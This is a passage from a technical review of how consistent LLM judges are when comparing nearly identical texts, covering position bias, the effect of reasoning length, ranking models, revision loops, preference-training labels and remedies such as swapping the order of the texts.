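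In a pilot with DeepSeek-V3, the model caught the error in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it first praised a response for steering the discussion towards practical steps, then, after the false report, called the same response an unnecessary and confusing tangent. One would expect this kind of reversal from case-building, but it was a single case, and the judge may have just been agreeing with the user, who had suggested the new preference.

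Wu also reports that judges accepted the false report more often when their original preference disagreed with the human label for the pair. Wu calls such preferences weak, but a judge can disagree with the label and still be confident, so this finding doesn't establish that similar texts make judges easier to mislead.

### Does the prompt simply demand a winner and a reason?

An LLM judge that must pick a winner and explain its choice will do so no matter what caused the choice. It could therefore reverse its verdict when the order of the two texts is swapped, and justify both verdicts, without any confirmation bias.

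Allowing ties reduces false preferences in some judges but not others, which suggests that being forced to pick a winner is not the whole cause. GPT-5-mini flipped less often on summaries when it could answer "Equal". But when Usami and colleagues allowed ties on reworded answers of equal quality, two of the three judges still named a winner almost every time.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) comes closest to testing this explanation on nearly identical texts. One model wrote two paraphrases with the same content, and five small open-weight models judged which was better. All the prompts allowed a tie. The judges almost never declared a tie when the prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. They declared one on about 71 to 84% of pairs when asked to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and on about 82 to 94% when they had to write notes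 with supporting quotations before scoring anything.

Allowing these judges to tie was clearly not enough to get ties, while the judging procedure made a large difference. The question "which is better?" may itself suggest that there is a difference, as the question about the stockings did. The simplest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so building a case in writing can't explain the lack of ties under that prompt. The advantage of writing notes first would fit either account. Tapwal and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or order flips for these pairs. A procedure that produces more ties may also miss real differences.

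The researchers also labelled one paraphrase as written by an LLM and the other as written by an older summarising program. Wrong labels changed the explanations considerably even when the verdict stayed the same, but the changed explanations did not necessarily favour the labels. By the researchers' measure, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25 to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's leaned towards the labels, compared with at most 10% for the other three judges.

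The link from position bias to confirmation bias therefore remains an inference. An order swap on nearly identical texts could test it, if the experimenter recorded the judge's preference in each order before the judge wrote anything. But even a judge that praised a detail in one order and criticised it in the other might only be writing reasons because the prompt requires them. The experimenter would also have to replace the one-sided reasoning with a balanced account and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably didn't affect the verdict.

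*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) edited the internal activations of 41 judges and found that the earliest point at which an edit could reverse the verdict was a median of 58% of the way through a model's layers. This helps locate where a verdict forms in a single pass through the model, but it doesn't track a preference through written reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first, which suggests that reasoning does more than justify a choice already made.

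## Does longer reasoning help or harm when the texts barely differ?

Longer reasoning helps when it uncovers a difference that the judge can check, such as a mistake in a calculation. When there is little to find, it can do harm by leading the judge to pick a winner where it would otherwise have declared a tie, and that choice may still depend on the order of the texts. Studies of reasoning in judges disagree, partly because most used pairs in which one text was clearly better.

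### What would count as over-reasoning?

A judge would be over-reasoning if extra reasoning made it declare fewer ties and raised its confidence (the probability it gives to its verdict) without making it more consistent. An experimenter can measure this by varying the amount of reasoning while keeping the model, the prompt and the pairs the same.

Consistency is the hardest part to measure, because the flip rate covers only decisive pairs. Suppose a judge without reasoning is decisive on 40 of 100 pairs and flips on 16 of them. With reasoning, it is decisive on 90 pairs and flips on 36. The flip rate is 40% both times, but the judge with reasoning contradicts itself on more than twice as many pairs. It also picks the same winner twice on 54 pairs instead of 24. Those extra winners are also errors if the texts are equally good, but many of them may be correct if a small edit made one text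 better.

*Overthinking* usually means a loss of accuracy when a model reasons for longer. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges that graded answers with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On one set of school mathematics problems, the higher limit reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 96.0% to 85.5%. The new errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working but a wrong result, where the judge followed the student's steps and accepted the result. But on a test of what pronouns refer to, the higher limit raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 71.4% to 94.6%.

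### Five judges with and without reasoning

LechMazur ran five models on the lightly edited stories with and without reasoning. In the table, the figure with reasoning comes first. Multiplying the flip rate by the share of decisive pairs gives flips as a share of all pairs. In the other decisive pairs, the judge chose the same story twice.

| Judge | Flip rate | Decisive pairs | Flips, of all pairs | Same story twice, of all pairs |
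|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% / 38.1% | 60.1% / 32.6% | 18% / 12% | 42% / 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.4% / 44.8% | 92.7% / 89.1% | 35% / 40% | 58% / 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.0% / 64.8% | 82.4% / 94.3% | 32% / 61% | 50% / 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% / 57.4% | 93.8% / 80.3% | 62% / 46% | 32% / 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.9% / 50.8% | 89.6% / 63.2% | 49% / 32% | 40% / 31% |

Reasoning lowered the flip rate of Opus, Sonnet and Grok. But it raised the number of flips for Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemma, because these models picked a winner more often.

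GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of over-reasoning. With reasoning, it was decisive on 13.5% more of the pairs but chose the same story twice slightly less often, so the whole increase came from flips. About two thirds of Gemma's extra decisive pairs were flips, more than the half that random choices would produce. Opus's flips rose by 6 points, but the pairs on which it chose the same story twice rose by 22 points. If those choices reflect real differences between the stories, reasoning made Opus a more useful judge despite the extra flips.

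Grok is the opposite of an over-reasoning judge, since reasoning made it both less decisive and much more consistent.

Some of these differences could be chance. If each judge saw about 190 pairs, as in the June version of the benchmark, a difference of less than about 10 points in the share of all pairs could easily be noise. The changes in flips for Opus and Sonnet are below that threshold, but those for the other three judges are not. The results contain only verdicts, so they can't show whether the judges became more confident. They also compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show what happens when a judge that already reasons does so for longer.

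### Reasoning makes verdicts more extreme

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured judges' confidence using the probabilities of the possible verdicts, which they call the judgment distribution. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without a brief written explanation before the verdict.

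Writing an explanation first always narrowed this distribution. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench answers, it was almost always nearly certain after explaining. The average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.065 without an explanation to 0.002 with one.

Tied scores were also rarer with an explanation when judges scored each answer separately. When the most likely score out of 9 was used, Llama-3.1-8B gave both MT-Bench answers the same score on 45% of pairs without an explanation and 25% with one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21% and 13%.

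The effect on order sensitivity depends on how one measures it. For each pair, Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the judge's preference in one order with its preference in the other. A gap of 0 means that order made no difference, and a gap of 1 means a complete reversal. They report the average gap and the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large gaps. These are the results when the judge had to choose a winner:

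| Judge and benchmark | Average gap, with / without explanation | Average squared gap, with / without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 / 0.087 | 0.083 / 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 / 0.132 | 0.100 / 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.357 / 0.329 | 0.193 / 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 / 0.355 | 0.174 / 0.172 |

Adding an explanation hardly changed GPT-4o's average gap on RewardBench but more than doubled its average squared gap. With an explanation, the two averages are nearly equal, so almost every gap must be close to 0 or 1. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4o's preference almost completely on about 8% of pairs and barely moved it on the rest. The figures without an explanation would fit a gap of about 0.43 on one pair in five and no gap on the rest. The explanation therefore didn't increase GPT-4o's total sensitivity to order, but concentrated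 it in fewer, more severe reversals.

High confidence doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge's verdict is reliable. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested LLMs that compared the relevance of search results. In about 75% of the pairs where swapping the order of the results led to contradictory verdicts, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

A narrow distribution over verdicts after one explanation doesn't guarantee the same verdict next time. Wang, Zhang and Choi had the judge write a single explanation by always choosing the most likely next token, then measured the probabilities that followed. A different explanation might have led to a different verdict with equal confidence. Testing this would require repeating the whole call, including the reasoning.

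### When more confidence means more flips

The earlier two-term model, with d for the perceived difference in quality and b for the push from position, shows why stronger confidence could help on some pairs and harm on others. Suppose reasoning reveals nothing new about the texts but multiplies both terms by four. With b = 0.6, the chance of picking the first of two equally good texts rises from 65% to 92%. Flip rates change as follows:

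| A's advantage before reasoning (d) | Flips before | Flips after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 43% | 17% |
| 2 | 24% | under 1% |

Longer reasoning makes verdict flips more common when the difference in quality is smaller than the effect of position, and rarer when it is larger. The same reasoning would therefore look helpful on a benchmark of pairs that clearly differ in quality and harmful on one of near-copies.

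Real reasoning can also change d, by finding an error the judge had missed, or change b. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters chose between economic options, either directly or after explaining their reasoning. With reasoning, the estimated position term grew in size for all four models. It went from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3, which reversed the direction of Qwen 3's bias. Choices also generally became more deterministic.

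*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) describes a similar process in models that answered two versions of the same prompt. As the models reasoned, they became more confident in whichever answer they were already moving towards. This removed disagreements between the two versions when both were moving towards the same answer, and strengthened them when they weren't. The same might happen when a judge compares two texts in both orders, though the paper tested fairness, not text comparison.

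The two-term model produces more flips without any search for supporting evidence, so an increase in flips doesn't by itself show confirmation bias. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) does report confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b's answers to factual questions. With more reasoning, the model's wrong answers first appeared earlier in the reasoning (17% of the way through instead of 46% on one test), and the model then repeated them with invented details. But an answer that appears after the same number of words comes proportionally earlier in a longer text, so this drop doesn't prove that the model settled on an answer sooner.

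### Do reasoning models prefer the last option?

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared models trained to reason at length with related models that were not. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a version of Llama 3.3 trained on R1's reasoning with the ordinary Llama 3.3. Each model chose between two answers to questions from four preference datasets, with the better answer sometimes first and sometimes second. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

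Researchers have concluded that reasoning models consistently favour the last option. They attribute this to the models having learned from examples in which long reasoning leads up to a final answer, so that they treat whatever comes last as the more considered conclusion. To test this, the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models then chose the later answer more often.

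Their figures for the DeepSeek pair suggest a different conclusion about the effect of reasoning:

| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3: accuracy with better answer first / second | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy with better answer first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 39% / 93% | 60% / 85% |
| Orca-DPO | 59% / 91% | 71% / 82% |
| Py-DPO | 61% / 93% | 76% / 79% |
| Truthy-DPO | 59% / 79% | 73% / 78% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model and the non-reasoning V3 both favour the second answer, but V3 does so much more strongly on every dataset. The researchers suggest that both may have this preference because DeepSeek's models share training data. If so, reasoning alone can't explain it.

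The two Llama models fit that explanation a little better. On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 was 25 points more accurate when the better answer came first, while the version trained on R1's reasoning was 11 points more accurate when it came second. But on Orca-DPO, both versions slightly favoured the first answer.

The inserted phrase shows that a hint of reflection can influence these judges, but not why they prefer the second answer when no such phrase is present.

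### Where reasoning makes judges more consistent

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached the most favourable result. They tested three small Qwen 3 models, which can run with their "thinking" mode on or off, so the same model could serve as its own comparison. The prompts were the same in both modes. The judges assessed RewardBench pairs in both orders, and the researchers measured order consistency on a sample of 1,000. These are the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters:

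| Category | Consistency, thinking off / on | Accuracy, thinking off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% / 95.3% | 95.1% / 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 72.8% / 80.0% | 60.1% / 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% / 93.4% | 84.2% / 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% / 96.4% | 77.1% / 96.1% |

Average consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, but most of the gain came from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and programming problems. A judge that works through such a problem can find out which answer is right, so the order of the answers matters much less. Consistency did not improve on ordinary chat, where it was already high.

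The hard chat category includes subtle comparisons, so it is more relevant to close pairs. If every verdict named a winner, the two columns give a rough breakdown of the errors. With thinking, the share of pairs on which the verdict flipped with the order fell from about 27% to 20%, and the share on which the judge chose the worse answer in both orders fell from about 26% to 11%. Most of the gain came from correcting these consistent errors, which swapping the order wouldn't have revealed.

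Thinking also made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) more accurate, but only slightly on hard chat and safety, where its accuracy stayed below 50%.

Wang, Lou and colleagues found the same advantage on questions with definite answers. They gave the judges multiple-choice questions with ten options and put the correct one first or last. In chemistry, V3's accuracy fell from 57% with the correct option first to 37% with it last, while R1's fell from 92% to 91%.

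These results are consistent with the flips in the story benchmark. Every RewardBench pair has an answer labelled better, so the judge has a difference to find, such as a wrong sum or a faulty line of code. An edited story may contain nothing comparable.

The effect of reasoning can also depend on whether the judge is allowed to declare a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench and measured the average gap between its preferences in the two orders. Writing an explanation reduced the gap from 0.355 to 0.312 when the model had to choose a winner, but increased it from 0.532 to 0.618 when the model could declare a tie. GPT-4o showed no such reversal.

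"Reasoning" means different things in these studies. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked ordinary models for a brief explanation, while Jayarao and colleagues used models trained to reason before answering. A judge that gives only a short explanation may pick a winner before it has checked anything.

### More reasoning on close answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* comes closest to directly testing reasoning length on close pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues collected 650 questions with two sets of six answers each. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different strength, and those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges compared every pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the two verdicts differed, including when only one was a tie. Zarei and colleagues call this total order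 disagreement.

All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 22% and 57%.

The researchers then ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning. It became more consistent with more reasoning, but they describe the gain as minor. This is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning generally makes judges less consistent on close answers. However, it comes from only one judge, and answers sampled from the same model can still differ much more than two edits of one story.

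Their results for other judges show where reasoning may be most useful on close answers. The table gives the share of inconsistent hard pairs for DeepSeek-R1 and for DeepSeek-V3, which wrote an explanation before its verdict but was not trained for long reasoning:

| Category | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Following precise instructions | 45.1% | 45.5% |
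| Mathematics | 27.6% | 49.0% |
| Safety | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| Focus | 43.4% | 53.3% |

R1's advantage is largest in mathematics and nearly absent in safety and instruction following. The models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A later model, DeepSeek-V3.1, did better than R1 in mathematics, with 21.4% of pairs inconsistent, but worse overall.

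Removing the explanation also had mixed effects on the hard set. When Qwen3-30B had to give its verdict directly, its consistency worsened by 52%, whereas DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved. Weaker judges may need to write out a comparison that stronger ones can make without writing.

More reasoning also had no uniform effect in other work from 2026, although none of it tested near-copies. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* varied the reasoning of gpt-oss models that scored texts with a rubric. The bias caused by the order of the score options rose and fell as reasoning increased, and agreement with human scores didn't reliably improve. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested four model families, with varying amounts of reasoning, on 30 items designed to reveal human cognitive biases. The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning.

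In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again with about four times as much reasoning. Its agreement with the reference grades was 84.0% both times, because the ten decisions that changed cancelled out. The cost rose from about $7 to $29. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Reasoning ought to help with checking a proof, so Gemini may already have been doing enough of it at its default setting.

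A higher effort setting doesn't guarantee that the model reasons more on a given call. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) raised one model's effort from low to the maximum in a forced-choice task and found no change in how strongly its choices depended on position. Visible thinking occurred in none of the calls at one end of the range and in only 21.8% at the other, so the experiment is a weak test of whether reasoning would have helped.

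## When does inconsistency on close pairs matter?

Inconsistency on close pairs does little harm when a judge ranks many texts of varied quality and sees each pair in both orders. It can do serious harm when the order is fixed, or when the next step depends on a single verdict on two close texts.

### The case for ignoring it

In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), Brocai and Becker argue that researchers wrongly reject good judges for being inconsistent on close pairs. They say that a well-calibrated judge should waver when two texts are almost equally good, and that its errors on such pairs barely affect a ranking.

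Their argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the earlier log-odds model without the position term. Each text has a strength θ, and text i beats text j with probability s(θᵢ − θⱼ), where s is again the logistic function. If the two strengths differ by Δ, the stronger text wins with probability s(Δ) and loses with probability s(−Δ). The ratio of these probabilities is e^Δ, so reversing a verdict changes the pair's log-likelihood (the log of the probability the model gave to the verdict) by exactly Δ. With a gap of 0.1, the stronger text should win 52.5% of the time, so a reversal is hardly surprising. With a gap of 3, it should win 95.3% of the time, and a reversal is about 20 times less likely than the expected verdict.

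This measures how surprising a reversal is, not how far it moves the ranking. Fitting the model matches each text's predicted wins to its actual wins, so every verdict counts as one win, whatever the gap. Brocai and Becker's other point, which is more important here, is that a judge that wavers on a close pair gives each text about half of the wins. This is roughly what the model predicts, and the errors average out over many comparisons. But wavering on a far pair keeps taking wins from the stronger text, which pulls good and bad texts towards the middle of the ranking.

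Brocai and Becker checked this with simulated judges that each agreed with simulated human verdicts 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges that disagreed mostly on far pairs recovered the human ranking much less accurately than those that disagreed equally often on all pairs.

### Six judges and two sets of school texts

They then tested six fairly small judges on two sets of real texts. CLEAR consists of reading passages that teachers compared in pairs for how easily students would understand them. ASAP 2.0 consists of student essays that people scored from 1 to 6. The researchers used 200 texts from each and showed the judges every pair in both orders.

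The table gives the figure for CLEAR first and ASAP second. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human ratings, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest. Rank correlation measures how well the judge's ranking matches the human one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Same verdict, close pairs | Same verdict, far pairs | Inconsistent pairs favouring first slot | Rank correlation |
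|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% / 74% | 90% / 85% | 61% / 21% | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% / 62% | 96% / 84% | 97% / 3% | 0.83 / 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% / 65% | 92% / 94% | 89% / 2% | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% / 77% | 97% / 94% | 89% / 2% | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% / 19% | 46% / 53% | 100% / 100% | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% / 78% | 96% / 95% | 99% / 86% | 0.83 / 0.74 |

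Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 9% of close CLEAR pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 72%. Yet Gemma-3-4B's rank correlation was 0.68, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on far pairs and at 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Only the correlation for far pairs was statistically significant.

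The correlation of 0.25 is weak evidence that close pairs don't matter. With 12 data points, it is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.7. The measure of success also depends more on far pairs, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 200 varied texts hardly changes the rank correlation. These pairs were also close in rated quality rather than wording, and two passages on unrelated subjects can be equally easy to read.

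The Bradley-Terry argument also doesn't explain Gemma-3-4B's inconsistency. A judge that chose at random between equally good texts would change its verdict on half of the pairs when the texts were swapped, but Gemma did so on 91% of close CLEAR pairs, always favouring the first slot. This didn't ruin its ranking because the researchers used both orders. Picking the first slot twice gives each text one win, so the position bias cancelled out and left the verdicts that Gemma had based on content. With one random order per pair, the bias would have added noise, and with a fixed order it would have favoured one side throughout.

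### Revising a draft in a fixed order

Suppose a program has a model revise a draft, then asks a judge to compare the two versions, always showing the old draft first. If the judge prefers the new draft, the program revises that one next. Otherwise it stops. Suppose each revision is a slight improvement, which an unbiased judge would prefer with log-odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time. If the judge has a bias of 1.5 in log-odds towards the first slot, the log-odds for the new draft become 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the judge prefers it only 27% of the time, although it is better.

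With a limit of ten rounds, the unbiased judge would accept an average of 1.6 revisions before stopping, and the biased judge would accept 0.4. Repeating the comparison in the same order and taking a majority vote would make the biased judge even less likely to choose a better new draft. With 11 calls, it would do so only about 5% of the time, because voting reduces the noise but not the bias.

A pull towards the second slot does the opposite. Even if the revisions made no difference to quality, a judge with a pull of 1.5 would prefer the new draft 82% of the time. It would accept nearly four useless revisions on average, and anyone reading the program's records would see what looked like steady progress.

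Choosing a fixed order that suits the judge is risky because the direction of the bias can change with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it favoured the first slot on 97% of CLEAR pairs and the second on 97% of ASAP pairs. Other judges lean heavily towards the second slot. Zhang and colleagues found 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict depended on the order, and it picked the second slot in both orders in 794 of them and the first slot in both orders in one.

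*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop like this. A model revises an answer and compares the new version with the previous one, for up to ten rounds, stopping when it prefers the old answer. The accepted answers form a chain, supposedly from worst to best, and the last one can serve as training data for another model. The researchers list swapping the two answers' positions among their safeguards. If the old answer always came first, a bias toward the first slot would end chains too early, and a bias toward the second would rank later answers above earlier ones that were just as good.

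Accepting revisions at random also does more damage if most revisions are harmful. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced. These loops used benchmark scores rather than LLM judges, so they are only an analogy. But if 20% of revisions were improvements and a judge accepted revisions at random, about 80% of the accepted ones would not be improvements.

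The "winner's curse" in the title means that the version with the best score has usually had some luck, so its score overstates its quality. In a further test, when 16 questions were used for selection, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on fresh ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A long run of wins from a noisy judge could exaggerate progress in the same way.

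A verdict of "no clear difference" is useful in such a loop because it gives the program a reason to stop. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only 11% of its runs, and Stroganov extended one of the remaining runs to 101 versions. To audit the changes afterwards, Stroganov had models compare, in both orders, answers produced under successive versions, and counted verdicts that flipped with the order as no distinguishable difference.

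### Nearly equal systems and preference cycles

Brocai and Becker concede that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder, for example when a leaderboard compares top systems that perform almost equally well. If the better of two systems wins 52.5% of comparisons with an unbiased judge, that lead would exceed the usual 95% margin of error after about 1,500 comparisons. A judge with a position term of 2 would need about 3,700, even with half of the comparisons in each order. Splitting the order evenly keeps the bias from favouring either system, but position decides so many verdicts that each comparison provides less information about quality.

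A judge can also contradict itself across several pairs by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can fit all of these preferences, which are called non-transitive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare models' answers to the same instructions, and averaged its preferences over both orders. Its preferences were non-transitive on 3.98% of instructions for three models of clearly different strength, and on 8.45% for three similar models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 21 to 23% of instructions however similar the models were.

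Position bias contributed to the non-transitive preferences, which were more common when order affected at least one of the three comparisons. But they also occurred when GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders in all three comparisons, so position bias wasn't the only cause. The judge may weigh different qualities in different pairs.

Some leaderboards compare each system with one fixed baseline instead of comparing every pair. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models this way, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B as the baseline, but below it with Claude 3 Opus. Sampling noise could also make models this close swap places.

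However, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the models' overall win rates when they averaged both orders, and a few when they used a single random order for each comparison. This supports Brocai and Becker's view that many contradictions on individual pairs cancel out in a large ranking. Brocai and Becker found practically no cycles on the school texts. Their judges more often failed to separate A from B or B from C, but preferred A to C. That can be correct, since two differences that are too small to detect may add up to a detectable one.

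### Choosing among several answers

When a program picks one answer to show a user, errors can't cancel out as they can in a large ranking. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* imitates this situation with its hard set, which has six answers per question from the same model. GPT-5-Chat gave inconsistent verdicts on 14% of easy pairs and 44% of hard ones. The paper's abstract reports inconsistency in nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its detailed results support that figure only for Gemini.

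People's verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Feng, Wang and colleagues showed the two orders of each pair to different people, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and don't directly measure order bias.

The researchers also calculated how many of the 30 verdicts on each set of six answers would have to change to fit a ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average on the hard set was 4.1. Its verdicts differed between the two orders on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs, and each of those needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.3 changes for cycles and other contradictions between pairs, so nearly all of the difficulty in ranking the answers came from pairs on which the two orders disagreed.

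Less consistent judges made more mistakes. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency correlated at 0.89 with the error rate on questions from RewardBench 2. Brocai and Becker found a weaker correlation, 0.56, between overall consistency and ranking accuracy. The two results are compatible because every wrong verdict raises the error rate, whereas errors can cancel out in a ranking.

An inconsistent judge can still provide useful information about close pairs, which is lost if every close pair is treated as a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures this with a recovery rate, which is 0% for choosing at random and 100% for always choosing the best answer. On 7,000 pairs, having GPT-5 compare the answers directly, instead of scoring them separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated,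 because 500 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The direct comparisons were correct on 66.3% of pairs with small quality gaps and 94.1% of those with large ones.

Direct comparison lost its advantage when the judge had to choose among four answers by comparing all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate scores, and GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they show that better results on single pairs don't guarantee a better final choice.

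Choosing the wrong text does little damage when the two are almost equally good. The same paper gives an example of four answers with quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Confusing the last three with each other lowers the quality of the chosen answer by at most 0.02, while missing the first lowers it by at least 0.20. The greater danger is a pair with similar wording and a large quality gap, like the two solutions to the circle problem described earlier.

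A later check can also limit the harm from a bad judgment. *Rehearse* (2026) describes an automated research system that proposes several changes to a machine learning experiment, has a judge compare them in pairs in both orders, and runs only the most promising. If the judge chooses badly, the system wastes a training run, but the run's result exposes the mistake.

### Preference labels for training

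Preference training usually turns each verdict into a label without recording how close the two texts were. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, a model learns to make the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one. If two texts are equally good and the judge picks one at random, the label mostly adds noise.

If the order is random, position bias has much the same effect as random label noise, because a model trained on the judge's labels never sees which slot a text was in. The bias is more harmful when the order correlates with something the model can learn. For example, if a developer always shows the older model's answer first, a bias toward the first slot would produce labels that favour the older model's style.

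*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) had a judge compare 382 pairs of samples from one small model in both orders. The texts in each pair came from the same prompt and differed in length by at most 100 characters. The judge picked the same text both times on 307 pairs, and only these became preference data. After training on 89 of them, the model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons, lost two and tied four. A small filtered set can therefore be enough to change a model's writing, but testing whether the filtering helped would require also training a model on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones.

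Filtering out pairs where the judge's verdict flips with the order doesn't remove preferences that are consistent but mistaken. GPT-5.5 usually preferred citation-like formatting in either order, so most such pairs would pass the filter, and another model trained on its labels would learn to add the formatting.

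## What reduces the inconsistency, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie when the verdicts disagree. This takes one extra call per pair and keeps position from determining the winner, but it doesn't help the judge detect differences it would otherwise miss. Other remedies produce more winners, fewer false winners or a better ranking, but they require more calls, miss some differences or need human labels. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these remedies reduces confirmation bias.

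### Judging in both orders

Under the usual rule, a text wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and every other outcome is a tie. In the two-term model, this means position favours neither text among the pairs that get a winner. Let d again be A's advantage as the judge sees it, and b the pull towards the first slot. A wins both calls with probability s(d + b) · s(d − b), and B wins both with probability s(−d − b) · s(b − d). The ratio of the first probability to the second is e^(2d), which doesn't depend on b.

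But b still affects how many pairs get a winner:

| A's advantage (d) | Pull (b) | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 53% | 7% | 39% |
| 1 | 2 | 26% | 3% | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 79% |

When A is better, the strong pull halves the share of pairs in which the judge identifies A as the better text. When the texts are equally good, any verdict that names a winner is wrong, and swapping their order doesn't prevent all of these errors.

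When d is zero, the two verdicts depend only on position and noise, so no way of combining them helps. A tie is then the right result. However, the rule also returns a tie on many pairs with a small but real difference.

Judging each pair twice, with the texts swapped, requires only that the position bias be the same in both orders of that pair, so the bias can differ between pairs. This is an advantage over contextual calibration, which takes a correction from a content-free input and applies it to real ones.

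Swapping the order of two texts does not correct a judge's preference for features of the texts themselves. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tried to pick out the best five of 30 answers using judges that favoured elaborate wording. Swapping the order and taking a majority vote recovered 61% of the best answers, the same as no correction, because the judges favoured elaborate wording in either position.

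### Repeating the swap

Swapping the order once leaves many pairs undecided, and more calls can settle some of them. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote over 24 calls, 12 in each order, as their standard. They tested three unnamed models on pairs of search results and on four sets of preferred and rejected answers.

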